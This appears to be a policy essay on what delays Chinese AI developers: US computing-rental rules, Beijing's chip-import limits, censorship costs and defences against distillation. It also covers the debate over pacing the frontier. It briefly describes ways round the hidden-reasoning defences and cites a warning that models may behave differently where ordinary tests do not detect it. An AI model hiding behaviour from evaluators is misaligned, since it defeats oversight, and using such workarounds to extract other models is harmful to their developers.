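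If political training and data filtering used 5% of a developer's computing power, they would delay it by about a week. If Beijing's limits on imported H200s kept developers from having 50% more computing power, the delay would be nearly two months. Losing half its computing power would set a developer back a little over three months.

The 5% and the H200 effect are assumptions, and the formula leaves out staff time, waiting and bad engineering. It still suggests that chip policy is the Chinese control most likely to delay developers by months, while censorship probably takes little computing power.

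Washington then restricted part of the supply that IFP had counted. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences when data centres outside the United States use advanced American chips to provide large computing services to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

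A cluster below the threshold is far too small for a flagship model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If 750 of them reach 30% of that speed, a training run the size of the largest Chinese ones takes:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 8.9 × 10⁷ seconds

That is nearly three years. Without a licence, Chinese companies can still rent enough chips abroad to run experiments or adapt an existing model, but not enough to train a new flagship model in time to compete.

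The rule gives operators that already provided these services 90 days to get a licence, and US officials will decide each case separately. Guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to VOA. Before then, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot has also looked for computing power in Europe, although this may not help if the service is above the threshold.

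### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

People familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that US measures had slowed both companies' work and could delay their next flagship models.

| | Z.AI's GLM-5.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected release | November 2026 | About January 2027, if Moonshot kept to its usual interval |
| Later estimate | First quarter of 2027 or later | Around the middle of 2027 |
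| Reported causes | Defences against distillation, then the US computing rule | Loss of overseas computing power; defences against distillation had already slowed its work |

Only GLM-5.5 had missed its date by late November. The estimated delay of about six months for K4 assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, which depends on licensing decisions that US officials had not yet made. By the rough formula above, a company would face a delay that long if it lost nearly three quarters of its computing power. Reuters' source did not say what share of Moonshot's computing power is overseas, only that the company rents computing power for training and gives priority to overseas providers.

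Z.AI partly worked around the delay to GLM-5.5, which is supposed to have about three trillion parameters. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If the claim is right, Z.AI will be set back by less than the full length of the delay.

The sources blamed American policy for the delays, not Chinese regulators, though they may have been reluctant to criticise their own government even anonymously. Beijing seems to share responsibility for the possible delay to K4. Moonshot needs overseas data centres partly because it cannot get enough good chips at home. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, and Washington's rule would hurt Moonshot much less if it could install some of them.

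### How much distillation helps

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation is most useful in post-training, so defences against it are likely to affect intermediate releases first. Limits on overseas computing power will have more effect on pretraining, which developers use to build the next flagship model.

Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, and other leading Chinese developers have also disputed that they owe their progress to distillation. But House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators concluded that much of China's apparent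 progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

Both explanations could be partly true. A better architecture helps a model learn more from any data, including another model's answers. Reuters' anonymous source said that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to use. Moonshot did not comment. If the source is right, Moonshot's statement about K3 doesn't fully describe how the company works now.

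The new defences mostly hide a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. A model seems to learn more from another model's reasoning than from its answers alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have each measured their own defences. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says that testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

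ChinaTalk gives several reasons to expect a smaller effect. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is particularly hard to protect, because the customer's computer has to receive the code and the instructions to edit files or run tests. A Chinese developer can test that code and train on the examples that work without seeing the hidden reasoning.

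IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is therefore closer to an upper limit on how far the defences could set China back than to a forecast. It is also uncertain, because there is little evidence on how much distillation improves a model. A ChinaTalk article argues that the total benefit of following American developers is somewhat larger, because a follower can also copy proven techniques and buy specialised training data months later for much less.

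### How control could help Chinese developers

A government that restricts companies can also make them more competitive, so an assessment has to weigh both effects. RAND expected in 2025 that research funding, subsidised computing time and support for talent would help keep Chinese AI at least a close second to American AI. Its examples include an $8.2 billion state fund for start-ups. But this support is industrial policy, and the government could provide it without censoring chatbots or restricting travel.

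China's most visible success is adoption abroad. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. It attributed this to low cost, the freedom to customise the models, and performance close to the frontier. The committee concluded that no American open-weight model matches their combination of price and performance.

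None of those attractions depends on the Chinese government's control over the models' output. American companies seem to have adopted the models despite their political training, so censorship has driven away fewer foreign customers than one might expect. It could drive away more if American politicians act against the models. The committee compares them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid to remove. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. That warning is more persuasive because the Chinese government is known for controlling what its companies' models say.

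Control may build more trust inside China. A hospital or city government can buy a filed service with less fear that a political scandal will force it offline. This probably helps companies that have passed filing compete with smaller ones, but all the large developers can use the same procedure, so it does not give any of them an advantage over OpenAI.

Popularity also brings in little money, and free downloads may not fund a company's next training run. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Lea thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 models compete in a price war. If officials discouraged open weights, developers might earn more from each user but lose many users.

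Keeping researchers at home could help China more directly. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to GovAI researcher Qian, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. An American company could therefore outbid DeepSeek for a few of its most important engineers, and losing them would badly hurt such a small team. Requiring approval for travel makes this less likely. The benefit is plausible but unmeasured. The low salaries and shortage of chips that make researchers easy to poach also make it hard to attract Chinese researchers from abroad.

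### The dispute over pacing

How far China trails the United States also affects American policy. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments. If they slow down more, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the largest possible lead, so that democracies have time to make AI safer. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell further behind.

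Qian replies that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington who wanted tighter export controls before any slowdown, none had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China makes every lead seem too small, because people who accept that Chinese models are behind then point to some other Chinese advantage.

She argues that these advantages would do little to close the gap during a slowdown:

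- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and extra power does not replace missing chips.
- China's government treats data as a national asset, but Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web. Developers in both countries pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.
- Prominent researchers have returned to China, but researchers of Chinese origin still made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

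Her argument is strong if the danger is that a Chinese developer builds the most capable model, but less complete if the danger is what China could do with a slightly weaker one. A model seven months behind the best could still be good enough for cyberattacks or military planning, and a larger American lead would not prevent that.

ChinaTalk's author questions Amodei's claim on different grounds, arguing that if Chinese developers depend on American models, an American slowdown will also slow them. If American companies kept each new model private for six extra months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to distil it. The public gap would look smaller, but the true gap might hardly change. The delay would give American companies more time to test their models before release without slowing their research.

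Cutting the computing power available to American developers would reduce their lead more. By the same rough arithmetic, halving it would set them back about three months, or about half of a lead of six and a half months. ChinaTalk predicts that such limits would shrink the lead but not eliminate it. The calculation assumes that China's chip supply does not improve much and that Chinese developers cannot steal the unreleased models. If either assumption is wrong, a long slowdown becomes much riskier.

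Beijing's own restrictions let Washington slow American AI development a little more without losing ground. If Chinese import limits delay Chinese developers by two months, American developers could take two months longer and keep the same lead. American officials cannot count on this delay, because Beijing could approve the pending imports of H200 chips at any time.

### Whether China thinks it is in a race

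Amodei's argument also depends on whether Chinese developers would keep advancing during an American slowdown. Many prominent figures in China say the country has different priorities. Qian cites Gong Ke, head of a research institute on AI strategy, as saying that spreading AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, contrasts China's focus on practical problems with the American pursuit of AGI.

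Others are more ambitious. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.AI, described a system that acts in the world, receives feedback, learns from it and changes its own model. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks AI could eventually surpass its training this way if it learns from the physical world as well as from stored data. Zhang gave his interview shortly before Z.AI sold shares to the public, so he had a reason to make the company's plans sound exciting.

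American developers mostly expect self-improvement to come from software, with AI agents writing the code and running the experiments for their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason some Americans think a lead of a few months could become permanent. Zhang and Wu favour self-improvement through robots and factories, which would be much slower because a robot can't repeat a physical task a million times overnight.

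Chinese laboratories are also working on the software version, though they do not call it that. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published work on a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, but these would not necessarily improve a leading model. MiniMax claims that AI writes most of its new code, though it is widely seen in China as a commercial company with no interest in AGI.

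Qian concludes that speeches and plans are a poor guide to how hard China is working to advance frontier AI. A company can automate its research to save money, even if no one there believes in AGI. The filing requirement wouldn't slow this work, because the rules exempt research and internal use.
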